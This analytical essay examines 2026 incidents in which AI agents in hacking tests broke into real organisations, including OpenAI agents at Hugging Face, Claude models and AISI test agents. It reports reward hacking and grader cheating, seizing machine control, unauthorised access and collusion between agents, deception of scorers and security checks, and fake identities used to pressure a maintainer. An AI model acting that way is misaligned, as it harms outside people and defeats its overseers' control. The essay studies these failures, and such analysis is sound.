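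### Where the aim came from

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the research model behind most of the attack had been learning to cheat for some time. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned the reward. Broken tasks had a similar effect. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it, so the agent took full control of its machine, changed the time from there, and also earned a reward.

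During one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to access. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common as before, but more of it was serious, such as sharing data. OpenAI thinks this began when the models extended what they had learned from authorised teamwork to situations where nobody had authorised it.

This incident was specification gaming in a leading company's ordinary training. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment had also used real training tasks, but the researchers had told the model how to cheat. On the origin question, the incident supports the claim that current training methods can accidentally reinforce unwanted behaviour, which can later appear in a much more serious form.

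OpenAI's evidence that the training caused the attack is weaker. The company found that rewarded cheating became more common before the attack, but it didn't report a comparison with a model trained the same way without those rewards. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder, describing METR's proposals for such investigations, lists the search for causes in training separately from what the agents did and why.

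It is also unclear how widely the goal would hold across settings. The cheating and probing occurred in office and programming tasks as well as in hacking tests. But in OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that the company uses in its products. If that result is right, the behaviour depended heavily on the setting.

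OpenAI cut off access to the research model after the incident, so nobody outside the company could test whether the goal would persist after correction. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the most direct experiment on how the goal arose, which would be to retrain the model and give it another impossible task.

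### How far the agents got and what stopped them

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator control over a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

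The incident is better evidence about means than AISI's simulated attacks, which had no defenders, because these networks belonged to real companies with security staff. It also somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument from numbers. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Agents divided up the work, specialised and handed over their notes. They also got in one another's way, and one complained that others had "ignored our pause requests".

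The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face shut it down. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by then all eleven of the most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some noticed they had lost access and decided to wait, and one posted on the message board that its route no longer worked. The activity inside OpenAI's network continued until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

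OpenAI had missed earlier chances to do so. One of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test, to measure what the models could do without them. The company now says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If OpenAI's judgment in hindsight is correct, the agents owed much of their success to missing defences, and the incident is weaker evidence of their ability to overcome people who were trying to stop them.

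The incident supports the claim that AI agents can break into a well-known company without a person directing them. It is weak evidence that they could keep control of anything once people resisted, because hardly anyone resisted until the end.

### Whether this aim could lead to mass harm

The agents' narrow goal of passing a test led them to seek things that were useful far beyond it. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed an interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure for the group to share. They often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful. This is small-scale power-seeking, and it supports one part of instrumental convergence, the claim that access and resources help with many goals. It doesn't show that the agents would have wanted lasting control over anything.

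Their goals were also limited in time. Many agents ran for days, and the one that started the main message board passed its research to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The project could therefore outlast any one agent. But the reported reasoning was about tasks, scores and other agents on the board, with no sign of plans for the world after the test.

The cooperation is more worrying. Agents with different tasks worked together, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding. Karnofsky's argument assumes that copies of an AI would be willing to coordinate against people, and here hundreds of them coordinated against the wishes of the people running the test. The test gave them a reason to, since they all expected the same scorer and a single trick could have helped everyone. Copies working for rival companies wouldn't have that reason, although some of these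 agents helped others even when they expected to gain nothing.

They also had very little to lose. A model that follows the rules on an impossible task can expect to score almost nothing, so even a small chance of success makes breaking them worthwhile. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The incidents don't show how the same agents would behave on a task they could solve honestly, or if they expected people to fight back.

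The agents seem to have had no plan against people. Nearly all the deception that Wijk and colleagues found was aimed at the automatic scorer or at automated security checks, and reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans was rare and weak. The agents also rarely thought of people as possible helpers. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered reporting what was happening, and none did.

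This lack of hostility is only partly reassuring, because the grid system was not hostile to the engineers either until they threatened its clear screens. But to cause mass harm, the agents would have needed a further-reaching goal, a reason to resist people who tried to stop them, and the ability to succeed, and the incident shows none of these.

### Telling a mistaken belief from a misaligned goal

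After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

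A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional is mistaken about its situation, but its goal may be exactly what its developers intended. One way to distinguish a mistaken belief from a misaligned goal is to check what the model does when it learns the company is real. If the belief was the only problem, the model should stop the attack.

| Agents | What they came to believe | What they did next |
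|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal research model | The target was real and had no connection with the exercise | Stopped the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published it, and 15 real systems ran it |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The target was real; in two runs, it also decided that the target must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four |
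| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | In many cases, that the attack was outside their task | Nearly all continued, and a few declined |

The research model is the clearest case of a mistake. Mythos 5 is harder to judge because it noticed the evidence but never accepted the truth. It decided that the year shown on the computers, 2026, proved the environment was staged. If a model tends to believe whatever lets it continue, its false beliefs may partly result from its goal. A single run can't show whether Mythos 5 has that tendency.

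Anthropic says that the models that recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But it mentions that assumption for only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, which leaves the other two unexplained. The company also says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". That is fair if it means a secret plan. But developers who ask a model to find a flag also expect it to leave real companies alone. A model that reliably pursues the flag without that limit has a slightly different goal from the one they intended, which makes it misaligned in the broad sense.

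OpenAI's agents have less of an excuse, because many understood that they didn't have permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them reasoned. Their false belief about the scorer explains why they thought the attack would be useful, but not why they were willing to carry it out.

The third set of incidents came from AISI's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. In late July, it ran its hacking tests 122 times. According to figures that Cyber Daily quotes, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes,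 says the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

These agents could have misunderstood what was allowed, since Out-Law reports that nobody had "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing online. But some of their behaviour is hard to explain by a missing rule. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Such an agent is trying to overcome someone's resistance by deceiving them. AISI's paper describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents knew they were real.

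AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in about one run in 12, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. The two rates can't be compared directly, because AISI counted failed attempts and deliberately gave its agents internet access. Neither figure estimates how often a model has a misaligned goal.

### How concerned and sceptical readers interpret the incidents

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", as Coxon did, and says that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. This claim is mostly about how a misaligned AI could cause catastrophe. The company's list of what went wrong in training addresses how misaligned goals arise, and someone could accept either explanation and doubt the other. AISI was more concerned about behaviour. According to Scientific American's *AI agents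 went rogue again*, AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in its own tests, at a severity it hadn't expected.

In a 29 July article, Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring, somewhat cautiously, what it could do. Wijk and colleagues' findings support his view that there was no malice. But they count against the article's further suggestion that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating, because agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was not intended.

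IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the warning signs it missed. These failures help explain why the agents got so far, but not why they started. Anthropic describes its own three cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. Its account does address why the models started, because it holds that they were mostly following the test's instructions. That explanation is convincing for the research model and least convincing for Opus 4.7.

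Out-Law also mentions unnamed commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This doubt concerns whether the evidence is genuine, so it would affect every question equally. The suspicion is reasonable when a company is the only source of information about its own product. It is harder to maintain now that outside investigators have examined the agents' records, though they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to do so. A government institute that sells no models has also reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests.

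### What each finding calls for

If agents attack outsiders because training rewarded them for cheating, developers need to change the training. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely. OpenAI can test whether this works by giving the retrained model impossible tasks of kinds it has never seen, with a tempting way to cheat, and checking whether it stops.

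If agents succeed because nobody has blocked their internet access or is monitoring them, developers need to limit the agents' access and improve their own defences, whatever the agents' goals are. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and has promised to tighten the security of its test environments and monitor them continuously. Developers can test measures like these by assuming that the agent is hostile and checking whether it can get out.

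Outside organisations can't retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so they have to rely on their own defences. Anthropic's models got into systems through basic flaws such as weak passwords, which the owners can fix without knowing how the models were trained. The same repairs would help against criminals who use AI. But limits on access protect less when an AI needs that access to do its job. An AI that runs a power grid has to be able to operate the switches, so its owners also need good evidence about its goals.
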